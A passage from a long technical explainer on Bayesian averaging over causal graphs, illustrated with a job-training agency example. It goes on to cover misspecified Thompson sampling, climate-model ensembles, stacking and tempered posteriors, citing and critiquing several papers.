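The integral averages over the unknown numbers $\theta$ within one graph $G$, and the sum averages over graphs. If the agency gives the first graph a probability of 0.6, the averaged effect of training is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0=0.06$. *Bayesian Model Averaging for Causality Estimation and its Approximation* (Horii, 2021) shows that in linear models such an average is the Bayes-optimal estimate of an effect, while an estimate from a single fixed model generally is not.

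### Too many graphs, and too little to tell them apart

Two variables allow three graphs: an arrow in either direction, or none. The number grows very fast. Pensar, Talvitie and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach for Estimating Causal Effects from Observational Data*, use a recurrence for adding up the weights of all graphs. If every weight is 1, it simply counts them:

$$a_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(-1)^{k-1}\binom nk\,2^{k(n-k)}\,a_{n-k},\qquad a_0=1.$$

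Each term counts the graphs in which $k$ chosen variables have no effects of their own and can each have any of the other $n-k$ variables as causes. The alternating signs correct for counting the same graph more than once. For three variables the sum is $36-12+1=25$.

| Variables | Possible graphs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 543 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
| 10 | About $4\times10^{18}$ |
| 20 | About $2\times10^{72}$ |

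Many of these graphs also cannot be told apart without an experiment. Suppose the agency also measures skills, and training improves skills, which help people get jobs. Training and employment are then related overall but unrelated among people with equal skills. The same pattern would appear if employment improved skills and skilled people sought training, or if skills led separately to both.

Graphs that imply the same pattern of independence are Markov equivalent. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova, 2026) states that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two others that are not joined to each other. If training and employment both caused skills, skills would be a collider. Training and employment would be unrelated overall but related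 among people with equal skills, so the data could single out that graph.

If the three equivalent graphs start with equal probabilities, each ends up with a probability of 1/3, however much data the agency collects. The arrow from training to skills appears in only one graph, so its probability is 1/3, while the arrow from skills to employment appears in two, so its probability is 2/3. More training leads to more employment in only one graph, so the agency can never be more than one-third confident that expansion would work.

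Pensar and colleagues describe the same limit for the size of an effect. As data accumulate, the posterior for the effect size narrows to a few values, each weighted by the number of equivalent graphs that imply it. Here the effect would equal its true value with probability 1/3 and zero with probability 2/3.

### How to get a probability for a graph

The direct method is Bayes' rule, with graphs as the candidate models:

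$$P(G\mid D)\propto P(G)\int P(D\mid G,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid G)\,d\theta.$$

The integral is the graph's marginal likelihood, or score. An extra arrow adds parameters, and the prior has to spread its probability over their possible values, so the arrow raises the score only if it improves the fit enough to offset that spreading.

With only training and employment, the score is easy to compute. A table of $N$ people has four cells, with counts $n_1,\dots,n_4$. If every set of four cell probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the score for an arrow in either direction is

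$$\frac{3!\;n_1!\,n_2!\,n_3!\,n_4!}{(N+3)!}.$$

The formula is the same for both directions. The table below compares its score with the score for no arrow, with matching priors and an initial probability of one third for each graph. Half the people trained, and the employment rates are 60% and 50% as before.

| People | Training → employment | Employment → training | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
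| 2,000 | 0.4997 | 0.4997 | 0.0005 |

The larger sample establishes that there is a link but gives no information about its direction, so the agency's 0.6 must come from outside the table, for example from experience with similar programmes. Kaptein likewise says that no practical method estimates the direction well when the possible cause is a yes-or-no variable. According to Ghosh and colleagues, only two Bayesian scores always give equivalent graphs equal values, one for categorical data, as here, and the BGe score for linear models with normal noise.

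For linear models with normal noise, Pensar and colleagues compute the exact posterior of a causal effect for up to 20 variables. The estimated effect of one variable on another depends only on the direct causes of the first, so all graphs that agree on those causes can share one calculation, and the algorithm does not have to visit $10^{72}$ graphs. With 20 variables, each variable has 524,288 possible sets of direct causes, and the algorithm takes on the order of 70 billion steps. The resulting posterior combines a spike at zero, for the sets that include the supposed effect, with a bell-shaped curve for each of the other sets.

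For larger problems, researchers sample graphs by Markov chain Monte Carlo. In *Bayesian Model Averaging for Data Driven Decision Making*, Papamichalis, Ray and colleagues (2021) start from one graph, change a few arrows at random, and accept or reject the new graph by comparing its posterior probability with the old one's. Dhir and colleagues warn that this process moves slowly through the many possible graphs, so it produces few effectively independent draws.

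Variational methods require less computation but can lose information about which arrows occur together. In the skills example, the arrow from training to skills and the arrow from employment to skills each have probability 1/3. An approximation that treated arrows as independent would give both together a probability of 1/9, even though the data have ruled out that graph. *SVI-DAG* (Zinage, 2026) uses a more flexible approximation that represents dependence between arrows. Judging each arrow separately causes the same problem when choosing a single representative graph, so *cyclinbayes* (2026) picks the sampled graph with the smallest total weighted distance to all the others.

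Kaptein instead applies the bootstrap to a causal discovery method, a procedure for finding the direction of an arrow. One such method fits one smooth curve to predict $Y$ from $X$ and another to predict $X$ from $Y$. If $X$ causes $Y$ and the noise is additive, the errors of the first curve are independent of $X$, while the errors of the second usually still depend on $Y$. Kaptein repeats the comparison on 100 resampled data sets and uses the share that favour $X\to Y$ as the probability that $X$ causes $Y$. This is a heuristic, as Kaptein acknowledges, and not a Bayesian posterior. If the method consistently favours the wrong direction, more data will push the probability of that direction towards 1.

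Dhir and colleagues skip the graph probabilities and train a neural network to produce the averaged prediction directly. They call this amortised inference, because the expensive work happens once, during training:

1. Draw a random graph, and random functions that determine each variable from its causes.
2. Generate a set of observational data from them.
3. Set one variable to chosen values in the same artificial world and record what happens to another.
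4. Train the network to predict that result from the observational data alone.

A network trained on enough such worlds learns to average over the graphs that could have produced the data. The choice of artificial worlds acts as the prior. In tests with three variables, Dhir and colleagues compared the network with four methods that average over graphs and one that picks a single graph. They scored each by the negative logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true results of interventions, so lower is better:

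| Method | Smooth random functions | Neural-network functions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 564 | 528 |
| Four graph-averaging methods | 629 to 644 | 588 to 851 |
| Single graph | 749 | 816 |

The single-graph method did worst on the smooth functions, but on the others it scored about the same as two of the averaging methods, which also assumed smooth functions. Averaging over graphs does not make up for a poor model of the relationships within each graph. The network's score also worsened, from 528 to 608, when Dhir and colleagues trained it on smooth functions and tested it on neural-network ones, but training on both kinds brought it back to 531. With 40 variables, the network scored 666, compared with 683 to 712 for the averaging methods they could still run and 986 for the single-graph method. On real measurements of 11 proteins, however, it only matched the best rival.

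Most of these methods assume that no unmeasured variable influences two measured ones. If unrecorded motivation leads people both to train and to find work, the posterior can concentrate on graphs with a false arrow between training and work. Ghosh and colleagues show that more data can make this error more likely.

### Pick the likeliest graph, or average?

Suppose the agency assigns probability 0.6 to the graph in which a training place adds 0.10 of a job and 0.4 to the graph in which it adds nothing. Each place costs as much as 0.07 of a job is worth. Under model selection, the agency acts as if the more probable graph were true and expands the programme, because 0.10 exceeds 0.07. Under model averaging, it uses the average effect of 0.06 and does not expand. Expansion would gain 0.03 per place with probability 0.6 and lose 0.07 with probability 0.4, for an average loss of 0.01.

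The two rules disagree when the probability that training works is between 0.5 and 0.7. Both reject expansion below that range and accept it above. If a place cost only 0.03, they would disagree between 0.3 and 0.5, and model selection would be the more cautious rule.

In general, averaging chooses the action $a$ with the lowest expected loss over all graphs:

$$a_{\text{MA}}=\arg\min_a\sum_i P(G_i\mid D)\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(a,G_i,\theta_i)\mid G_i,D\big].$$

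Kaptein proves that this rule is optimal if the true graph is among the candidates and the priors are right. The proof is that the sum is the expected loss, which the rule minimises. If the graph probabilities are badly wrong, or no candidate graph is right, model selection can do better.

Kaptein gives three conditions for averaging to make a worthwhile difference: the graph must be fairly uncertain, the graphs must recommend substantially different actions, and the loss must be sensitive to the action. The paper combines them in a lower bound on the expected saving,

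$$\kappa\,\Delta\,\min\{P(G_1\mid D),P(G_2\mid D)\}\,P_{\text{err}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the sensitivity of the loss, $\Delta$ is the distance between the two recommended actions, and $P_{\text{err}}$ is the probability that selection picks the wrong graph. The bound cannot be correct in general. With a cost of 0.03 and a probability of 0.6, it promises a saving of at least $0.03\times1\times0.4\times0.4=0.0048$ per place. But both rules then expand the programme, so the saving is zero. The three conditions are necessary, but averaging must also lead to a different decision.

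Kaptein also ran 6,400 simulations with two variables, either of which was equally likely to be the cause. The relationship was either curved or had noise that varied with the cause, features that can help discovery methods infer the causal direction. The task was to choose how strongly to intervene, under a quadratic loss. Averaging lowered the mean loss by 0.103 overall, by 0.144 with the curve-fitting method described above, and by 0.062 with a simpler regression method. The reduction was larger in small samples, where the direction was less certain. In a straight-line fit, it shrank by about 0.05 as the sample size rose from 10 to 500 observations.

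The size of this advantage is doubtful, because the loss in the paper counts the cost of intervening twice. If $E$ is the true effect and $\lambda$ the cost weight, the best action is $a^*=E/(1+2\lambda)$, which already allows for the cost. The simulation then scores an action by

$$\tfrac12(a-a^*)^2+\lambda a^2,$$

which favours actions smaller than $a^*$. Averaging multiplies the action by a probability, so it gains from this even when there is nothing to hedge against. For example, take $E=2$, $\lambda=0.9$ and a probability of 0.6 for the true graph. Model selection takes the best action, 0.71, and has a loss of 0.46, while averaging takes 0.43 and has a loss of only 0.21. With the cost counted once, as in the paper's general formula, the losses are 1.29 and 1.40, and selection is rightly ahead.

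The distortion is smaller when the penalty for intervening is small. At $\lambda=0.1$, averaging still reduced the loss by 0.186 and 0.083 with the two discovery methods, so it probably helps in these simulations, as the theorem suggests.

Kaptein gives an example where averaging supposedly fails. The loss is zero if the absolute value of the effect times the action exceeds a threshold, and a large $M$ otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the effect is 0.5 under one graph and −0.5 under the other, with equal probabilities. One graph might recommend the action 1 and the other −1. Averaging these actions gives 0, so the loss is $M$ under both graphs. Model selection picks 1 or −1, and the loss is zero.

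But the formula for $a_{\text{MA}}$ averages losses, not actions. The action 0 has an expected loss of $M$, the worst possible, while the action 1 clears the threshold under both graphs and has an expected loss of zero. The formula therefore chooses an action such as 1 and does as well as model selection. (The loss also jumps at the threshold, which breaks the theorem's assumption of continuity. That assumption is there to guarantee that a best action exists, and here one exists anyway.)

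The example still shows why averaging recommendations can be a mistake. Kaptein's introduction describes averaging as weighting each graph's best policy by the graph's probability. For the training programme, that would mean building 60% of the new places, with an expected loss of 0.006 per planned place, whereas building none would lose nothing. Averaging actions is safe with the quadratic loss used in the simulations, because it gives the same answer as choosing the action with the lowest average loss.

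### What an experiment adds

*The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (Lungu, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) examines how fast a posterior can learn the direction of an arrow between two variables in a linear model with normal noise. Suppose $Y=X+\text{noise}$, where $X$ and the noise both have variance 1. Then $Y$ has variance 2, and the reverse model $X=\tfrac12Y+\text{noise}$, with noise variance 0.5, gives the same joint distribution. So for any observational data, each direction has parameter values that fit equally well.

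They prove that if the variables are linked and the graphs start with equal probabilities, the posterior probability of the true direction approaches

$$\frac1{1+\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the prior density that the wrong direction gives to its matching parameter values, divided by the density that the true direction gives to the true values, after converting both to the same scale. The BGe score makes $\rho=1$, so the probability of the true direction stays at one half. If $\rho=1/3$, it settles at 0.75, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence. If $\rho=3$, it would settle at 0.25. The posterior did favour the wrong direction in one of their simulations.

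The result depends on the form of the model. Lungu and colleagues mention earlier proofs that observational data can identify the causal direction if the noise is not normal, or if the noise variances are known to be equal. In the example above, the noise variances are both 1 in the true direction and are 2 and 0.5 in reverse, so anyone who knew that the noise variances were equal could rule out the reverse model. Kaptein's simulations relied on other departures from this case, curvature and uneven noise.

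An intervention separates the two directions without such assumptions. If we set $X$ to a value $x$, the average of $Y$ moves when $X$ causes $Y$ and stays put otherwise. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of $N$ data points are observational and the rest come from the intervention. If $X$ does cause $Y$, the posterior probability of the wrong graphs shrinks roughly like $e^{-N D(\eta)}$, with

$$D(\eta)=\frac12\ln\frac{\eta\,\sigma_o^2+(1-\eta)\,\sigma_i^2}{(\sigma_o^2)^{\eta}\,(\tau^2)^{1-\eta}},\qquad \sigma_o^2=w^2v+\tau^2,\quad \sigma_i^2=w^2x^2+\tau^2.$$

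Here $w$ is the strength of the effect, $v$ the natural variance of $X$, and $\tau^2$ the noise variance of $Y$. With $w=v=\tau^2=1$ and $x=1$, the rate simplifies to $D(\eta)=\tfrac12(1-\eta)\ln2$. In the long run, each interventional observation multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by about 0.71, and twenty of them cut the odds by a factor of about 1,000. With observational data alone, $\eta=1$ and the rate is zero.

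Observational data remain useful. If $Y$ causes $X$, setting $X$ has no effect on $Y$, which rules out $X\to Y$ but cannot show whether the two are linked. The correlation in the observational data shows that they are. Even when $X$ is the cause, observational data can speed up learning if the effect is moderate and the intervention is small compared with the natural variation in $X$. If there is no link, the posterior converges on that conclusion much more slowly, with an error that shrinks only like $1/\sqrt N$.

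Dhir and colleagues saw a similar benefit in their neural network. When observational data couldn't identify which of two variables caused the other, the network's predictions stayed wrong however much of that data they supplied. Adding just five interventional observations brought the predictions closer to the truth.

The training agency can also calculate the value of an experiment. If it knew the graph for certain, it would expand only if training works, for an expected gain of $0.6\times0.03=0.018$ per place, compared with 0 for doing nothing. For 10,000 places, that is worth as much as 180 jobs. A real trial would leave some uncertainty, so it would capture only part of this value. If half the people without training find work, a pilot that randomly assigns 100 people to each group would capture about 40%, and one with 1,000 in each group about 97%.

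In genetics, experiments can cover a whole network at once. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (Han, Vo and Brown, 2025) used experiments that altered the activity of individual genes in human cells. The method first estimates the total effect of each of 521 genes on every other, then infers which effects are direct. It produces a posterior probability for each possible arrow, which biologists can use to decide what to investigate next. Han and colleagues report that these probabilities held up across subsets of the data and in a separate experiment. However, the method requires at least one intervention on every gene, and few policymakers could intervene on every variable in their own networks.

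### Reporting value and risk

When experiments aren't possible, a decision maker can at least see how risky each option is. Papamichalis and colleagues consider a software company that wants people to use its app more. Improvements such as lower battery use are expensive to build and should go to every user once built, so the company can't test them against each other first. For each possible intervention, their method reports the expected value minus cost and the variance, both averaged over sampled graphs.

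The company's staff supply the prior by giving a probability for each arrow. The method multiplies these probabilities together and excludes any graph with a loop. If the effect of an intervention can't be worked out under a particular graph, the staff supply their own mean and variance for an action with unknown consequences.

Papamichalis and colleagues applied this to simulated app data with 19 variables and about 100,000 rows, and obtained 141 graphs. These are the averaged effects on usage:

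| Variable to change | Expected effect | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Usage variable 9 | 0.555 | 0.048 |
| Device variable 12 | 0.414 | 0.083 |
| Usage variable 13 | 0.401 | 0.031 |
| Usage variable 17 | 0.394 | 0.053 |

If all four cost the same, only variables 9 and 13 are worth considering. Variable 9 has a larger expected effect and a smaller variance than variables 12 and 17. Variable 13 has a smaller effect than variable 9 but also less risk. Options like these two, which no alternative beats on both measures, form the Pareto front. The company then chooses between them, and might maximise expected value or use a cautious rule such as maximin.

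The staff's prior can change the result. Papamichalis and colleagues varied the prior for a single arrow and recalculated the effect. The standardised effect was about 0.97 at a prior of 0.5 and hardly changed at higher priors. But if the staff doubted that the arrow existed, the estimate fell, which could have led them to dismiss a useful change.

A single variance also combines two risks that differ greatly in size when many people are trained. Suppose the agency trains 10,000 people. Luck in individual careers would typically change the number with jobs by about 50, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. Uncertainty about the causal graph does not cancel out, because the same graph applies to everyone. Training creates either about 1,000 jobs or none, depending on which graph is correct, which gives a standard deviation of about 490 jobs. A report to the agency should therefore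 state the disagreement between graphs separately.

The agency can also use the ensemble to find which arrows are responsible for the risk. In a linear model, each directed path from one variable to another contributes the product of its arrows' strengths, and the total effect is the sum of these contributions. If training raises skills by 0.5 and each unit of skill raises employment by 0.2, the path through skills contributes 0.10. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) examines the part of the posterior where the total effect is unusually large or small and identifies the arrows and paths that explain that effect. With this method, the agency could find that nearly all the graphs in which expansion fails lack the arrow from training to skills, and then test that arrow first.

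In *Causality, Transformative AI and alignment*, Hobbhahn and Seiler worry about AI systems that don't keep track of such alternatives. People tend to see causes where there are none, as in the many simple explanations that follow elections. Hobbhahn and Seiler fear that AI systems could end up with the causal model of a political pundit instead of a scientist if they pick up this habit from their designers or from human writing.

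In a reply on the forum, a reader proposed that an AI keep an ensemble of causal models with different structures. For two factors $A$ and $B$, the ensemble would include models with no link, with $A\to B$, with $B\to A$, and with a third factor $C$ that causes both. Each model would predict what the AI will observe and what will happen if the AI intervenes, and Bayes' rule would raise the probability of the models that predict best.

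The predictions about interventions are essential because a correlation between $A$ and $B$ eliminates only the first structure, and an AI that only observed could stay undecided among the other three indefinitely. If setting $A$ leaves $B$ unchanged, $A\to B$ is eliminated, and if setting $B$ also leaves $A$ unchanged, only the common cause remains. Including $C$ is an advantage over methods that consider only measured variables, but somebody still has to decide which factors to include, a problem the reply explicitly leaves unsolved.

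## When every model in the set is wrong

A list of candidate models may leave out the true one. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith divided problems into three classes by whether this has happened, and *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes them. In an M-closed problem, one of the listed models is true, though nobody knows which. In an M-complete problem, the true model exists but is not on the list, and we use simpler models because they are easier to compute or explain. In an M-open problem, we know the true model is not on the list, and we cannot write it down. The Bayesian regret bounds for Thompson sampling and the proof that model averaging is optimal both assume an M-closed problem, but most problems outside a simulation are probably M-open.

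### Confidence in the least bad model

In an example from Yao and colleagues, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The list has eight models, all normal with variance 1, with means of 1, 2 and so on up to 8. They start with equal probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare two success rates, also measures how bad a model with density $p$ is when the true density is $g$:

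$$K(g,p)=\int g(y)\ln\frac{g(y)}{p(y)}\,dy.$$

For two normal distributions with variance 1, this is half the squared distance between their means. It is 0.08 for the model with mean 3, 0.18 for the model with mean 4, and at least 0.98 for the others.

Each observation $y$ adds $\ln(p_3(y)/p_4(y))$ to the log odds of mean 3 against mean 4. On average this equals $K(g,p_4)-K(g,p_3)=0.10$, so after $n$ observations the odds are typically around $e^{0.1n}$, or about 22,000 to 1 after 100 observations. In the long run, the posterior probability of mean 3 approaches 1, even though mean 3 is wrong. In general, the posterior concentrates on the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, a result Robert Berk published in 1966.

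The posterior can also put high probability on the second-best model. After 100 observations, the log odds have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. The model with mean 4 is ahead in about 16% of samples of that size, and has a probability above 0.99 in about 7%. If the true mean were 3.5, the two models would be equally bad and the posterior would never settle permanently on either. In a large sample, it would almost always put nearly all its probability on one model, and each model would be favoured in half of such samples.

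A model's posterior probability is the probability that it is right, assuming that some model in the set is right. A model that fits badly can therefore have a posterior probability of 0.999 if the others fit worse.

### When the belief chooses the data

Berk's result applies to data that don't depend on the decision maker's beliefs. In a bandit, those beliefs determine which arm to pull and therefore which data arrive. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* classifies how Thompson sampling behaves in a bandit with two arms and two models, both of which may be wrong.

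Let the rewards be normal with variance 1, and let $g_i$ be the true mean of arm $i$. Under one model arm 1 is better, and under the other arm 2 is; call them the arm-1 model and the arm-2 model. Their predictions for arm $i$ are $a_i$ and $b_i$. A pull of arm $i$ changes the log odds in favour of the arm-1 model by an average of

$$\Delta_i=\tfrac12\big[(g_i-b_i)^2-(g_i-a_i)^2\big],$$

which is positive when the arm-1 model is closer to the truth about that arm. If $\pi$ is the current probability of the arm-1 model, Thompson sampling pulls arm 1 with probability $\pi$, so the expected change in one round is $\pi\Delta_1+(1-\pi)\Delta_2$. The long-run behaviour depends on the two signs:

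| Regime | Which model the results favour | Belief in the long run | Reward lost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | Each arm's results favour the model that recommends it | Certain of one model, depending on early luck | Nothing, or the whole gap between the arms |
| Uniform dominance | Both arms' results favour the same model | Certain of that model | Nothing, or the whole gap between the arms |
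| Self-refuting | Each arm's results favour the model that recommends the other arm | Never settles | A fixed part of the gap |

If both models recommend the same arm, the agent always pulls it, and Berk's result applies to the data from that arm.

A model can dominate another, fitting better on both arms, and still lead to the worse choice. Suppose the true means are 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.3 for arm 2. A model that predicts 0.3 and 0.4 is closer on both arms than a model that predicts 1 and 0. Thompson sampling will settle on the closer model and pull arm 2 from then on, although the other model would have led it to arm 1, the better arm.

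In a self-confirming case, the true means are still 0.5 and 0.3, but the arm-1 model predicts 0.5 and 0, and the arm-2 model predicts 0 and 0.3. Each model is right about the arm it ranks higher and underestimates the other. A pull of arm 1 moves the log odds by an average of $\tfrac12(0.5)^2=0.125$ towards the arm-1 model, and a pull of arm 2 moves them by an average of $\tfrac12(0.3)^2=0.045$ towards the arm-2 model. Once an agent believes the arm-2 model, it pulls arm 2, earns an average of 0.3 as predicted, and becomes more confident in that model. A few dozen pulls of arm 1 would discredit the model, but the agent almost never pulls arm 1, so it loses an average of 0.2 per round indefinitely.

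The expected change is zero at $\pi=0.045/0.17\approx0.26$. Above that point the belief tends to rise and below it to fall, though luck can carry it across. If we treat the log odds as moving in small steps, an agent who starts with odds of $o$ in favour of the arm-1 model ends up certain of it with probability

$$\frac{0.25\,o}{0.25\,o+0.09}.$$

An agent who starts at even odds therefore locks on to the worse arm in about a quarter of runs. (An appendix to the paper gives the zero-change point, 0.26, as the probability of ending on arm 1. The main theorem defines that probability differently, and here it is close to three quarters.)

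The agent could escape by giving arm 1 at least 27% of the pulls regardless of its belief, which is a lot of exploration. Keeping a separate normal distribution for each arm's mean would also work, because that wider family allows every pair of means, including the true one.

In a self-refuting case, the arm-1 model predicts 1 for arm 1 and 0.3 for arm 2, while the arm-2 model predicts 0.5 and 1. Each model is too optimistic about the arm it recommends and right about the other. Pulls of arm 1 move the log odds by an average of 0.125 towards the arm-2 model, and pulls of arm 2 move them by an average of $\tfrac12(0.7)^2=0.245$ towards the arm-1 model. Acting on either model therefore brings lower rewards on average than it predicts, which shifts belief towards the other model. The paper proves that the belief keeps fluctuating between 0 and 1, with a stable long-run distribution.

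Because that distribution is stable, the log odds have no long-run trend, so their average change must be zero. If $\bar\pi$ is the long-run share of pulls that go to arm 1,

$$-0.125\,\bar\pi+0.245\,(1-\bar\pi)=0,\qquad \bar\pi=\frac{0.245}{0.370}\approx0.66.$$

The agent pulls the better arm in 66% of rounds and loses about 0.068 per round, however long it continues. In the small-step approximation, the probability of the arm-1 model is above 0.9 about a fifth of the time, so an observer could easily think the agent had reached a conclusion.

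The share depends on how quickly each arm's results reduce belief in the model that favors it. Changing the arm-2 model's prediction for arm 2 from 1 to 0.6 would make the model more accurate but lower the better arm's share of pulls to 26%. The randomness of Thompson sampling is not the cause either, because the same equation gives 66% for a greedy agent, whose belief also keeps crossing the point where the two arms look equally good.

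The paper applies this to a firm that learns about demand while setting prices. Suppose the firm believes that raising the price by 1 reduces sales by 1, and that sales at price $p$ are either $12-p$ (the optimistic model) or $8-p$ (the pessimistic model). The best price is 6 under the optimistic model and 4 under the pessimistic one. If true sales are $12.5-1.5p$, the firm underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price. At a price of 6 it sells 3.5 on average, which is closer to the pessimistic prediction of 2 than to the optimistic prediction of 6. At a price of 4 it sells 6.5, which is closer to the optimistic prediction of 8 than to the pessimistic prediction of 4. Each price therefore produces evidence for the model that recommends the other price, and the firm keeps switching between them indefinitely, although a price of 4 brings in 26 per period and a price of 6 only 21.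 A firm that overestimates its customers' sensitivity cannot end up in this cycle, but it can settle on the wrong price.

The agent becomes less likely to keep fluctuating among all the models as the list grows. If the average evidence from each model's preferred action points in a random direction, the paper shows that the chance of a balance that includes every model is $2^{1-M}$ for $M$ models, which is 1/2 for two models and 1/512 for ten. With a long list, the agent is more likely to discard most of the models and either become certain of one or cycle among a few.

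### What the spread of an ensemble measures

An ensemble's users face the same problem when none of its members is right. According to Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*, it has become common to use collections of climate models to quantify uncertainty about the right model structure. The argument for reading probabilities off the spread of their predictions needs three premises:

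1. The members are independent, so their errors tend to cancel and their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.
2. The members are a fair sample of the plausible models, so if half of them predict more rain, the probability of more rain is about one half.
3. The truth is among the models that the members sample.

Climate science is a good test because researchers have examined all three. In *Ensemble modeling, uncertainty and robust predictions*, Parker (2013) distinguishes perturbed-physics ensembles, which consist of versions of one model with different settings, from multimodel ensembles, which consist of different models.

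Climate models are often not independent of each other. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were. Strong similarities appeared among models from the same institution, models that shared an atmospheric component, and successive versions of one model. A 2013 follow-up with the same main title found that most models in the next generation were closely tied to their predecessors and that some modeling groups exchanged ideas and code. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma et al., 2023) traced the models' code and sorted them into families, whose members often have similar climates.

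Shared code is only one reason climate models have errors in common. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, add that modellers learn from the same textbooks and papers and face the same limits on computing power. At the time, no group could simulate individual clouds over the whole globe for a century, so every model had to approximate them.

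A simple calculation shows what shared errors do. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a part common to all members, with variance $\rho$, and a part of its own, with variance $1-\rho$. The members differ only through their own parts, so their spread reveals nothing about the common one. The average of $M$ members has an error variance of

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}.$$

With 20 members and $\rho=0.5$, the standard deviation of that error is 0.72. Someone who assumed independence would calculate 0.16 from the observed spread. The 20 members reduce the error only about as much as two independent ones would, and adding more barely reduces it further. Networks trained from different seeds can have the same problem when they converge to nearly the same function.

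Nobody draws climate models at random from a population of plausible ones. Stainforth and colleagues point out that even within one model, the sampling depends on arbitrary choices. A modeller can describe ice in clouds by how fast it falls or by the inverse, how long it stays up, and get identical simulations. Suppose the fall rate lies between 0.5 and 2 in some unit. Sampling the rate uniformly gives two thirds of the ensemble members a rate above 1, while sampling the inverse uniformly gives only one third a rate that high. The share of members that predict an outcome therefore depends on which quantity the modeller samples, even though that choice adds no information about clouds.

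The premise that one model in the set is true fails for climate models. We know before running a climate model that no choice of settings would make it match the real climate, a problem Stainforth and colleagues call model inadequacy. Their ensemble contained several hundred versions of one model, and no version's average winter temperature in the Mediterranean was consistent with the observed average at a significance level above 0.0002.

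They therefore consider it futile to weight models by their fit to past observations. Suppose one model misses an observed average by 5 standard errors and another misses it by 7. With normal errors, Bayes' rule favours the first by $e^{(49-25)/2}$, or about 160,000 to 1. Neither model is realistic, so this is again misplaced confidence in the least bad model.

Climate models have improved since 2007. In their follow-up, the genealogy researchers found that the newer ensemble agreed better with observations and no longer included the poorest models. But better agreement with the past does not make the models independent, and it is weak evidence about conditions that nobody has observed. Weather forecasters can check their predictions against the outcome every day, but a climate model is replaced before anyone can check its projections for several decades ahead.

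Agreement among models still has some value, but as *Robustness of climate models* explains, it may come from an error they share. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked when agreement gives special reason to believe a prediction, and whether climate models meet those conditions. Parker concluded that agreement alone did not show that a prediction was likely to be true. Other evidence can show this. Stainforth and colleagues treat human-caused climate change as well established, and they have more confidence in projections of global average temperature than in regional ones because simpler calculations based on energy balance support the global projections.

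The spread can still serve as a lower bound on uncertainty. With twice the pre-industrial carbon dioxide, 408 versions of one model gave changes in Mediterranean winter rainfall from −28% to +20%. Stainforth and colleagues expect this range to widen as researchers explore more models and settings, so they call it a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty. A water company could at least reject a plan that fails somewhere inside the range. The bound is not strict, because new evidence could narrow the range by ruling out some of the versions at the extremes.

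Another reply is to correct for dependence by giving less weight to models with many relatives. If three near-copies predict 4 degrees of warming and two unrelated models predict 2 and 3, the plain average is 3.4, while counting the three near-copies as one model gives 3. Kuma et al. found that weighting by family partly reconciled two generations of models that had predicted different amounts of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Such weights cannot correct an error that every family shares.

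Stainforth and colleagues prefer to report a range of possibilities without probabilities. They also suggest taking the models that predict each possible outcome and reporting how well the best-matching one reproduces present observations. This avoids false precision, but a decision maker can't maximise expected value with a range alone and needs another rule, perhaps one that allows for aversion to ambiguity.

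### Remedies and their costs

**Stacking** chooses weights for how well the combined models predict, instead of for how probable each model is. For each observation $y_i$, we fit every model to the remaining data $y_{-i}$ and record the probability density it gives to $y_i$. We then choose weights $w_k$, none negative and adding up to 1, that maximise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k).$$

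In the example with a true mean of 3.4, the weights approach about 0.62 for the model with mean 3 and 0.38 for the model with mean 4. The divergence from the truth falls from 0.08 to about 0.01, but the stacked prediction still has a variance of 1.24 instead of 1.

Stacking also works well when the list contains near-copies of a model. After 15 typical observations, the model with mean 4 has a posterior probability of 0.18. If the list contained ten copies of that model, each with the same prior probability as every other entry, their combined posterior probability would be 0.69. Yao and colleagues point out that extra copies don't change the stacked prediction. Stacking is also less sensitive to vague priors. If the data constrain a parameter to between −1 and 1, widening its prior standard deviation from 10 to 100 hardly changes the model's predictions but divides the model's posterior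 probability by roughly ten.

Yao and colleagues tested the methods on data that depended on 15 variables. When each model used only one variable, stacking predicted best, and the advantage of Bayesian averaging over picking a single model disappeared as the sample grew. When the list included the full model, stacking found it in large samples. Bayesian averaging did worse even though the problem was M-closed, because the priors within the models were poor. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) justifies this use of held-out data in Bayesian terms when the true model is not on the list.

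Stacking weights, however, are not probabilities that the models are true. They are also unstable in small samples; Yao and colleagues found that the approximation used to compute them was poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. The weights depend on how well the models predict data like those already collected, so stacking causal graphs on observational records would not show which of two equivalent graphs gives the right effect of an intervention.

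**Fractional posteriors**, also called tempered posteriors, make the data count for less. With $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$p_\alpha(m\mid D)\propto p(D\mid m)^{\alpha}\,p(m),$$

so each observation counts as $\alpha$ of one. In the earlier example of 100 website visits from ten people who always or never clicked, $\alpha=0.1$ gives a standard deviation of 0.14, the same as counting each person once. But somebody has to choose $\alpha$, and if the model was right all along, a low value just slows learning.

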